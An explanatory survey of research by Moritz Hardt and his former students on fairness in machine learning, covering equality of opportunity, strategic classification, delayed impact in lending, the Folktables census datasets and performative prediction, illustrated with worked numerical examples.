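# Moritz Hardt's students and collaborators and their influence on research into fairness, performativity and evaluation

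## The researchers and the ideas they started from

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist who studies what happens when institutions use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a place at a university. He directs the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, and previously taught at the University of California, Berkeley. Seven younger researchers, six of them his doctoral students at Berkeley, worked out many of his best-known ideas with him. Four of the seven are now professors.

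Their work is mainly about what happens when someone acts on a prediction about a person, and how to tell whether the model behind the prediction is good. Juan Perdomo, whose dissertation *Performative Prediction* (2023) appears under his full surname, Perdomo Silva, uses the example of a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack in order to prevent one. If the treatment works, the patient stays well and the high estimate looks like a mistake, so simply counting mistakes would lower the model's score even though its prediction helped the patient.

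Hardt came to these questions from research on privacy. His 2011 Princeton doctorate was on privacy and fairness in classifying sensitive data. He recalls in idw's announcement of his Tübingen appointment, *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, that differential privacy (a way to publish statistics while limiting what anyone can learn about one individual) led him to other social questions that computer scientists had ignored for decades. He then worked at IBM Research and Google before joining the Tübingen institute part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022. The group started from two 2016 papers, one on equality of opportunity and one on strategic classification, neither of which was written by any of the seven.

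### Who they are

The joint work expanded rapidly in 2018. Lydia Liu, Hardt and colleagues studied how lending rules affect a group's later credit scores, and Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Hardt studied how defences against gaming burden honest applicants. In 2020 Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published a theory of models whose use changes the data they predict. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) provided new census datasets for fairness research. Mendler-Dünner and Hardt then studied the power of the firms that run digital platforms and later, with Zrnic and Eric Mazumdar, what platform users can achieve by coordinating their data.

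Hardt's own web page, as of October 2026, lists nine former PhD students, six of whom appear in the table.

| Name | Role | Doctorate | Second adviser | Main joint work with Hardt | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lydia Liu | PhD student | Berkeley, 2022 | Michael Jordan | *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| John Miller | PhD student | Berkeley, 2022 | Benjamin Recht | *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018); *Retiring Adult* (2021) | Anthropic |
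| Smitha Milli | PhD student | Berkeley, 2022 | Anca Dragan | *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Juan Perdomo | PhD student | Berkeley, 2023 | Peter Bartlett | *Performative Prediction* (2020) | Assistant professor, New York University |
| Tijana Zrnic | PhD student | Berkeley, 2023 | Michael Jordan | *Performative Prediction* (2020); *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) | Assistant professor, Stanford |
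| Frances Ding | PhD student | Berkeley, 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt | *Retiring Adult* (2021) | Meta |
| Celestine Mendler-Dünner | Postdoc, then group leader | ETH Zurich | – | *Performative Prediction* (2020); *Performative Power* (2022) | Professor, ETH Zurich |

According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Celestine Mendler-Dünner*, Mendler-Dünner took her doctorate at ETH Zurich in collaboration with IBM Research, then spent two years as a postdoc at Berkeley and two as a group leader in Hardt's new department, which she helped to build. She became one of the ELLIS Institute's first principal investigators in 2023, and her group moved to ETH Zurich in September 2026. Hardt now has twelve doctoral students in Tübingen, ten of them with a second adviser. Florian Dorner, Ricardo Olmedo and Guanhua Zhang, among others, have published on how to test models.

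The column of second advisers matters for credit because some of the work these researchers are known for grew out of their work with those advisers. Zrnic (2023), in *Prediction and Statistical Inference in Feedback Loops*, brings together performative prediction and prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many model predictions with a few true labels to correct the predictions' bias. Jordan, but not Hardt, co-wrote the paper that introduced that method. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, deals mostly with how a machine can infer what people want from what they do, and the central framework comes from a paper she wrote with Hong Jun Jeon and Dragan. Liu, whom Hardt and Jordan advised jointly according to MIT CSAIL's *EECS Special Seminar*, devoted about half of her dissertation, *Social Dynamics of Machine Learning for Decision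 Making*, to matching markets, a subject she had worked on with Jordan. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, credits Ludwig Schmidt, a co-author of *Retiring Adult*, as a de facto third adviser.

Author order is only a partial guide to who did what on these papers. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Perdomo first and Hardt last on *Performative Prediction*. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher. But ML Anthology's entries for *Retiring Adult*, *Performative Power* and the paper on collective action list the authors alphabetically, so Hardt's early place in them doesn't indicate his role. Hardt did not co-write all of the follow-up work. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic wrote *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), on finding good performative models, without him.

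### Model, loss and risk

In this literature, a model is a rule that uses what an institution knows about a person to guess something it does not know. A bank, for example, knows an applicant's features x, such as income and missed payments, and wants to guess the outcome y, which is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The parameters θ are the numbers that determine the rule, and training a model means choosing them.

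A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the guess was for one person. With squared loss, a guess of 0.8 costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the applicant repays and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if the applicant defaults. The data distribution D describes how common each combination of features and outcome is in the population, and the risk is the average loss over it:

R(θ) = E over (x, y) drawn from D of ℓ((x, y); θ)

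If 80 in 100 applicants repay, a model that predicts 0.8 for everybody has a risk of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. This is the lowest risk possible with a constant prediction, though a model that uses the applicants' features may have a lower one.

The bank can't observe D itself, so it works from a sample of past customers, which it splits into a training set and a test set. It chooses θ using the training set and holds back the test set, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and perform better there than it would on new data. In principle, as Miller explains, practitioners use the test set only once, so the average loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the risk. But in practice they reuse it repeatedly, adjusting the model each time. Miller studied this habit for his doctorate, and Hardt later discussed it in a book on benchmarks.

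Even a perfect estimate of the risk would leave out a good deal. The formula uses the same D whichever θ the bank picks, so it assumes that the bank's decisions don't affect applicants or their finances. Perdomo Silva identifies this as the central assumption of supervised learning (the standard method of learning from examples with known outcomes), and performative prediction drops it. Risk is also an average, so it can be low even when a model often errs on a small group. Suppose a model errs on 2% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and on 30% of people in the remaining 10%. Its overall error rate is only 4.8%.

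### Equality of opportunity

Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro took up the problem of uneven errors in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their criterion concerns only the people who truly qualify, which for a lender means those who would repay. A model satisfies equality of opportunity if it accepts them at the same rate in every group:

P(accepted | qualified, group A) = P(accepted | qualified, group B)

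Each side of the equation is a true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model accepts.

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and that 60 would repay in group A but only 30 in group B. The bank lends to everyone above a single credit-score cut-off. It accepts 48 of the 60 good borrowers in A, or 80%, and 18 of the 30 in B, or 60%, which breaks the rule that these rates must be equal. The bank can meet the rule by lowering the cut-off for group B until 24 of the 30 get loans, which is also 80%. The lower cut-off will also let in more people who default, say 7 instead of 3, so the bank makes six more good loans and four more bad ones.

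Overall acceptance rates can still differ. If the bank also accepts 6 people in group A and 7 in group B who will default, it lends to 54 people in A and 31 in B. This violates an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates regardless of who qualifies. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model, which would accept exactly the 60 people in A and 30 in B who would repay. They also defined a stricter condition, equalized odds, which also requires equal acceptance rates among people who do not qualify. The repaired rule does not meet this condition, because it accepts 15% of the 40 future defaulters in A and 10% of the 70 in B.

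The criterion is appealing partly because it is practical. A lender can keep its scoring model and change only the cut-offs, which requires just three columns of data: score, group and outcome. But as the 2016 paper points out, two situations with quite different causes can produce the same three columns, and the criterion can't distinguish between them. It also relies on recorded outcomes to determine who is "qualified", and a bank rarely learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid. Separate cut-offs by race would in any case conflict with US lending law.

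Nancy Cole, a specialist in educational testing, had already proposed the condition in 1973 for selection by test scores, as Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell pointed out in a 2019 history of test fairness. The phrase "equality of opportunity" comes from political philosophy. Hardt, Price and Srebro linked the two, provided the procedure for adjusting a finished model, and brought the condition to an audience in machine learning that had mostly not read the testing literature. In their work on delayed impact, Liu and colleagues took up the further question of whether four more defaults and six more good loans leave group B better off.

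### Strategic classification

In the lending example the applicants stood still. Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters let them move in *Strategic Classification* (2016). (Wootters had been an intern with Hardt in 2014.) An institution announces a classifier f, a model that sorts people into accepted and rejected. Each person starts with features x and may change them to some other features z, at a cost c(x, z). People pick the features that maximise benefit minus cost:

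x′ = the z that maximises f(z) − c(x, z)

Suppose a loan is worth 100 to any applicant and the bank's cut-off is a score of 650. Applicants can raise their scores, perhaps by moving debt between cards, but each extra point costs them 4 and doesn't make them better borrowers. An applicant at 630 pays 80 to reach the cut-off and comes out 20 ahead. An applicant at 620 would have to pay 120, so doesn't try. Everyone above 625 gets a loan, and the bank, which had good reason to set the cut-off at 650, now lends to people it meant to refuse.

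The bank can anticipate this. If it announces a cut-off of 675, people who started below 650 won't find it worth paying to reach it, so the bank again accepts only the borrowers it wanted. But those who started between 650 and 675 were acceptable all along, and they now have to pay up to 100 each to qualify. Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt later called the average of such costs the social burden.

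The 2016 paper measures success by the institution's accuracy after people have responded. It gives an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy for a class of cost functions that includes the one in this example. For arbitrary costs, it proves that even a good approximation is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method to exist.

The structure is a Stackelberg game, a standard model in economics in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had already used it in 2011 for problems such as spam filtering. The underlying worry is older, and Zrnic connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The 2016 paper contributed a compact definition that others could prove theorems about. The definition is compact because it relies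 on strong assumptions: everyone knows the classifier exactly, everyone calculates correctly, and changing one's features never changes whether one truly qualifies. The last assumption fails when, for example, a student studies harder for an admissions test and becomes better qualified as a result.

### Three kinds of uptake

Later researchers can take up ideas like these in different ways. They may reuse a term with its definition, as when they report true positive rates by group under the heading of equality of opportunity. Using the phrase for fairness in general is a weaker connection. They may instead use a dataset or a tool, such as Folktables, the Python package that Miller maintains for working with US census data. Or they may extend or dispute a result, as members of the group have done with their own work. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Meena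 Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt questioned the assumption that everyone responds perfectly to a classifier.

A citation count adds one for each of these, and one for every paper that mentions the work only as background reading. For example, UCI Adult, the dataset that *Retiring Adult* set out to replace, comes from a 1994 census survey. Ding (2024) reports in *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning* that hundreds of research papers used it as a basis for developing and comparing fairness methods. *Retiring Adult* cites the dataset to argue against relying on it, but a citation count does not distinguish it from the papers that used the data.

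Citation counts also don't show who is citing. *Retiring Adult* is a chapter in both Miller's and Ding's dissertations, and the theory of performative prediction fills a large part of both Perdomo's and Zrnic's. A database that indexes dissertations could count these as four works building on two papers, when the four had mostly reprinted their own joint work. Counts also miss a programmer who calls a ready-made equality-of-opportunity function from a software library, because that programmer cites nobody. Telling these cases apart requires reading the citing work to see how it uses the idea and whether Hardt or any of the seven helped write it. Even then, a close collaborator such as Jagadeesan, who also wrote *Performative Power* with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, is hard to classify as inside or outside the group.

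## Fairness judged by what decisions do to people

### Lending and later credit scores

In the lending example, equality of opportunity made the bank lower group B's cut-off, which led to six more repaid loans and four more defaults. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked how such a change affects the group's credit scores afterwards. In their simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so the six extra repaid loans add 450 points and the four extra defaults subtract 600. Group B's average score still rises, because its members repay 24 loans and default on only 7, but it rises by 7.5 points, compared with 9 under the single cut-off.

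By the same arithmetic, a borrower who repays with probability p can expect a score change of 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 2/3. If a default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns, its expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. So borrowers whose probability of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8 would, on average, benefit from loans that the lender doesn't want to make.

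The delayed impact on a whole group adds these changes up:

Δμ = sum over scores x of π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender accepts, and Δ(x) is the average score change from a loan at that score. People refused a loan add nothing to Δμ, because the model assumes a refusal leaves scores unchanged on average. The outcome curve plots Δμ against the group's acceptance rate, with the lender accepting the highest scores first. The table gives five points on the curve for an invented group of 100 people, with profit as a multiple of what one repaid loan earns.

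| Acceptance rate | Repayment probability of the last 20 accepted | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | +12.75 | +15 |
| 40% | 0.85 | +21 | +20 |
| 60% | 0.70 | +22.5 | +10 |
| 80% | 0.50 | +15 | −20 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −1.5 | −70 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 40% of the group. The group's average score rises most at 60%, and any rate between 40% and about 64% raises it more than the lender's own choice does. Above that range the score rises less than at 40%, and close to 100% it falls. Liu and colleagues call a rise in the average score improvement, no change stagnation and a fall decline. They proved that a profit-seeking lender never causes decline if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. A fairness rule can cause decline by leading the lender to lend too much.

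Under a rule of equal acceptance rates, the lender chooses the single rate that maximizes total profit. If the disadvantaged group is small, that rate will be close to the one the lender would choose for the majority alone. At 55% the group in the table would improve more than with no rule, and at 80% it would improve less. A group with weaker scores could decline at 80%. Equality of opportunity can also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. When the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one sits lower, equality of opportunity can bring improvement where equal acceptance rates cause decline. With other distributions, equal acceptance rates can be better for the disadvantaged group. Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to that group. If the lender already accepts 90% of the group's good borrowers, who cluster at the top scores, and only 80% of the other group's,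 it can comply by refusing some good borrowers in the disadvantaged group.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They took the score distributions and repayment rates of white and Black borrowers from the data and assumed that a repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, equal acceptance rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equality of opportunity and plain profit-seeking both changed it by about the same amount, without lowering it. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was so cautious that neither fairness rule lowered the average. The result therefore depends on the lender's costs as well as on the rule.

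They also suggested that the lender aim at the outcome directly, by raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it could while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the table, a lender willing to give up 10 units would accept 60%. This works only if the lender knows the outcome curve.

### One step and an assumed curve

The obvious objection is that nobody had measured the curve. The scores were real, but Liu and colleagues assumed how they would change after each loan. Their model also stops after one round of lending, which they defended by arguing that institutions periodically review their rules and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender. Others had already looked further ahead, including Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, who modelled a labour market in which a temporary rule of equal hiring rates leads to lasting equality. Their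 argument is close to older economic work on affirmative action.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replaced the assumed curve with records of what happened to people after past decisions, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. Those records reflect the old model's decisions, so the paper's algorithm, ELF, reweights them to correct for this. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new one would approve 80%, each approved applicant of that kind counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times. ELF returns a new model only if the reweighted data show with high confidence that the model meets the chosen requirement, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

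The guarantee holds only if the effects of decisions haven't changed since the data were collected, which is a strong assumption when outcomes take years to appear. The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A bank that always refused people below 650 has no record of how loans turn out for them, and they are the people a lower cut-off would affect.

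In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo adapted the lending model to ask when a fairer rule is also better for the lender. They treated the problem as performative prediction because borrowers' scores change after the first decision, and the lender then applies the same rule to the changed population. Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender little now, and the applicant may return with a better score after repaying.

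They tested the idea on the credit-score data, assuming that a default cost the lender five times what a repayment earned and that a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. Fairness meant reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group, and its weight in the lender's objective ranged from 0 to 1. With the original score changes of +75 for a repayment and −150 for a default, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. A weight of 0.19 lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from 655 to about 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. But when fairness meant equalising the two groups' rejection rates, the rule also tightened lending to white applicants, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

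The most useful warning from Valdrighi and colleagues is that a lender's gain in accuracy is weak evidence that borrowers gained. In an extreme case where repayment never raised a score and default still lowered it, accepting more Black applicants made the lender's later decisions more accurate, because applicants defaulted, their scores fell, and refusing them became correct. They still assume how scores change and study a single step, although they cite other work on many steps, which found that imposing a fairness rule at every step can fail to produce fairness over the whole period.

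### What qualified people pay

Applicants can also bear costs before the decision. In the strategic classification example, good borrowers between 650 and 675 had to pay to qualify once the bank raised its cut-off. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave this cost a formula:

social burden of f = E[ the lowest c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1 ]

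Social burden is the average, over people who truly qualify (y = 1), of the minimum cost of changing their features enough to be accepted. Suppose four applicants who would all repay have scores of 630, 655, 670 and 700, and each extra point costs 4. At a cut-off of 650, only the first applicant faces a cost, 80, so the social burden is 20. At 675, the costs are 180, 80, 20 and 0, and the social burden is 70. The measure counts the first applicant's full 180, even though they wouldn't pay that much for a loan worth 100. Milli and colleagues chose this definition so that it wouldn't depend on people responding perfectly.

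They proved that the trade-off holds whenever larger improvements in a person's apparent chance of repaying are harder to make. A lender has to raise its cut-off to be more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming, and this always increases the social burden. Earlier work had aimed for the cut-off that is most accurate after everyone has responded, which has the highest burden of all the sensible choices. Milli and colleagues argued that in many cases a lender or other decision-maker should choose a cut-off between that one and the one that ignores gaming. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid agency has to guard against false claims, but the people who most need help may find it hardest to change how they look on paper.

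The burden also falls unequally. Each point might cost one group 6 and another 4, perhaps because the first group's members earn less and can't pay down debt as easily. If the two groups have identical scores, the gap in social burden is then 10 at the lower cut-off and 35 at the higher one. Even with equal costs, a gap can arise if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this in the same credit-score data, where Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who did. The gap grew with the cut-off at every cost per point they tried, though those costs were again assumptions. Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied similar harms at the same time, and found that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs could leave everyone worse off.

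Independent researchers have since applied the measure to algorithmic recourse, the advice that a refused applicant gets on what to change. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) uses Milli and colleagues' definition and tries to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. It also points out that equality of opportunity does not guarantee similar burdens. For example, a lender may accept 80% of the good borrowers in each of two groups, while the refused borrowers are 5 points short in one group and 50 points short in the other.

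### Gaming and real improvement

The work described so far treats changing a feature as gaming, but Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, looked at when the change makes someone better qualified. Suppose a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing builds skill, the company has encouraged improvement. But if contributing is only something skilled programmers tend to do, the extra contributions raise applicants' ratings without improving their skill. The data on past applicants can be the same in both cases.

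The paper measures improvement as the average true outcome after people respond to the classifier, minus the average before. It proves that any method that finds a rule with positive improvement whenever one exists could also be used to work out cause and effect. In the proof, one of two linked variables, such as skill, is the outcome, and people can change only the other, such as contributions. The method must find a rule that raises skill if contributions cause skill, and must report failure if skill causes contributions, because then no rule can raise it. The result shows which way the link runs, and repeating the test for every linked pair gives all the directions, which generally can't be learned from observational data alone.

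The practical lesson is more modest than the title suggests. Miller and colleagues say theirs is not a hardness result, since a company can learn about causes by running experiments. A good rule can use features that aren't causes. An exam mark doesn't make anyone skilled, but rewarding it can raise skill if studying is part of the easiest way to get a better mark. The paper is also a criticism of the group's own work, because it shows that constructing the kind of cost function Milli and colleagues had assumed requires causal knowledge too.

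Economists had studied incentives of this kind since the 1970s, and the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky had made much the same distinction between gaming and improvement in 2018. The group contributed the formal definition and the proof. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), by researchers outside the group, drops the assumption that true outcomes stay fixed when features change. It gives a learning algorithm that has to account for both how people will respond and how their responses will change the outcome.

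### Replacing the old census data

These results suggest that a fairness rule's effect depends on the population. For years, though, researchers had tested such rules mainly on one population, the 48,842 people in the UCI Adult dataset. The task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The dataset's documentation didn't make clear which census survey the data came from. Ding and colleagues traced it to a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey and rebuilt the dataset with 49,531 people and their actual incomes.

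This let them examine the $50,000 cut-off. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Nearly nine in ten Black people and women were therefore below the cut-off, so a model could be accurate for them by nearly always predicting a low income. A standard model was right for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. This is unusual, since models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups. Meeting either demographic parity or equality of opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Researchers who used only the original task would have underestimated how much accuracy is lost by meeting these fairness criteria.

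The replacement uses data from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million US households receive each year and must answer by law. Its five prediction tasks are shown here with 2018 data for the whole country. The last column shows results for gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard method for data in tables.

| Task | What the model predicts | People | Accuracy of one constant guess | Accuracy of boosted trees |
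|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago, ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed, ages 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

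Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The Folktables package downloads them and lets users define new tasks, including income tasks with other cut-offs.

Adjusting group cut-offs to equalise acceptance rates reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. A model that equalised rates in one state often failed to do so in another. Time made less difference than location, as models trained on 2014 data were only slightly less accurate by 2018 and the gap between groups hardly changed. An unadjusted national model was 81.7% accurate and predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. A national adjustment nearly closed this gap but lowered accuracy to 79.2%. Separate models and adjustments for each state also nearly closed it, with 80.2% accuracy.

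Ding and colleagues also argued that more data and time don't automatically reduce disparities. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 points in the rebuilt 1994 data and 14.8 points in the much larger 2018 data. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because $50,000 was a high income in 1994 but fairly ordinary by 2018, when about 37% of the people in the income task earned more.

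### Has Adult retired?

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021, just before the replacement for Adult appeared. They found Adult in 118 of them, more than any other dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, still describes Adult as one of three de facto benchmarks, and adds three of the new tasks because the standard datasets have known problems. Two papers from mid-2026, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* on privacy and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* on auditing, also use the new income data alongside Adult rather than in place of it.

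Other independent researchers also use the new data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models on all five tasks. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses the income data to study how models perform when the state or year changes, and has little to do with fairness. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* and *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, both from October 2026, drop the $50,000 cut-off and predict income itself. The second also reports that the Folktables package renumbers its rows, so a user who looks up incomes in the original table by row number can attach them to the wrong people without any warning.

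The lesson about geography has had less effect. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), the auditing paper and the demographic parity paper all use only 2018 data from California for their income tasks. The privacy paper pools 2018 data from California, Texas and New York. *Fairness under Prediction Error*, however, analyzes California and Texas separately to check whether its results hold in more than one state.

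## Predictions that change what they predict

A bank's model can change the outcomes it predicts, unlike models trained on the census tasks, which don't change anybody's income. If the bank judges an applicant likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt use this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where they work out what counts as a good model when the data depend on the model. Strategic classification and delayed impact are special cases of their framework.

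### Older sources

In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even if people react to it. If some voters like to back a winner, a candidate's vote share might be 0.4 + 0.2ŷ when pollsters publish the forecast ŷ. A forecast of 40% would then produce a vote of 48%, but a forecast of 50% would produce 50%. There is always a forecast that comes true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square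 to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, it refers to utterances such as "I promise", which perform an action instead of describing one. Sociologists later applied it to economics. Michel Callon argued that economic theories help make the markets they describe, and Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo showed how a formula for pricing options became more accurate as traders used it.

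The 2020 paper applied these ideas to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person and can change people's features as well as their outcomes. It also examined what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model, as most do.

### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed data distribution D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

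PR(θ) = E over (x, y) drawn from D(θ) of ℓ((x, y); θ)

The parameters now appear twice, so a good model can be defined in two ways. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

An institution can check stability by collecting data after deployment and seeing whether another model fits the data better. Optimality is much harder to check, because those data don't show what would have happened under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing the institution observes will contradict it, even if a different model would do better once deployed.

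The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the effect of the prediction. If μ and ε are both 0.2, ordinary learning on data from before any model influenced the coin finds θ = 0.2. But deploying that model changes the coin, and the best fit to the new data is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. Further retraining gives 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching 0.25.

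| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when x = 1 | Actual chance of heads when x = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

With squared loss, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3. This optimal model predicts 83.3% for a coin that lands heads 76.7% of the time. It has the lowest risk because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The stable model predicts the exact probability of heads for the coin it produces, but its risk is higher because that coin is less lopsided.

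### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of the 2020 paper says when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance r apart, turning one model's data distribution into the other's takes an average shift of at most εr per data point.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change. (The slope is taken with respect to θ.)
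- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, θ_PS, and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so each round of retraining divides the distance from 0.25 by five, taking it from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

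The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Retraining on the data from θ gives the model G(θ), and retraining on the data from φ gives G(φ). The average loss on the data from φ has zero slope at G(φ), its minimum. Switching to the data from θ moves the points by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ on average, so the slope at G(φ) becomes at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity means that the slope at distance r from the minimum is at least γr. G(φ) is therefore at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ away from G(θ), the minimum on the data from θ. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single model.

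Perdomo and colleagues showed that each assumption is necessary by constructing, for each one, an example where it fails and retraining never settles. In one example, the loss is a straight line in θ, so it is convex but has no curvature. The best model is always at one end of the allowed range, and each deployment tilts the line the other way, so retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however small ε is.

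They also proved that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So when predictions have little influence, an institution that keeps retraining ends up close to an optimal model. The bound is too loose to guarantee much when predictions have a lot of influence.

To test the theory, they simulated a lender using records of 18,357 loan applicants, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of ten features, which were how much of their available credit they used and how many open credit lines and property loans they had. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary. A variant that adjusts the model one small step at a time also converged for small ε, although none of the values tried met the theorem's condition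 for that method.

The simulation used real applicants' records, but a formula set how much each applicant's three features changed in response to the model. It assumed that these changes never affected who would default. The results show how retraining behaves if people respond this way, but they are not evidence that people do.

### Cut-offs

The least realistic assumption is that similar models produce similar data. Suppose that a clinic treats everyone if the predicted risk of illness is at least 1/2 and nobody otherwise, that treatment always works, and that untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts 1, everybody gets treatment and stays well, so retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 0. Then nobody gets treatment and everybody falls ill, so retraining gives 1 again. This example, adapted from one in the 2020 paper, has no stable model.

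Schools use cut-offs too. Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Hardt and Rediet Abebe used nearly a decade of data to evaluate an early warning system that Wisconsin's public schools use to find students at risk of dropping out. They found that the system ranked students accurately by risk. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't reliably rule out that it had no effect. As with the doctor's estimates of heart-attack risk, accuracy is an awkward measure of success, because an effective warning should help prevent what it predicts.

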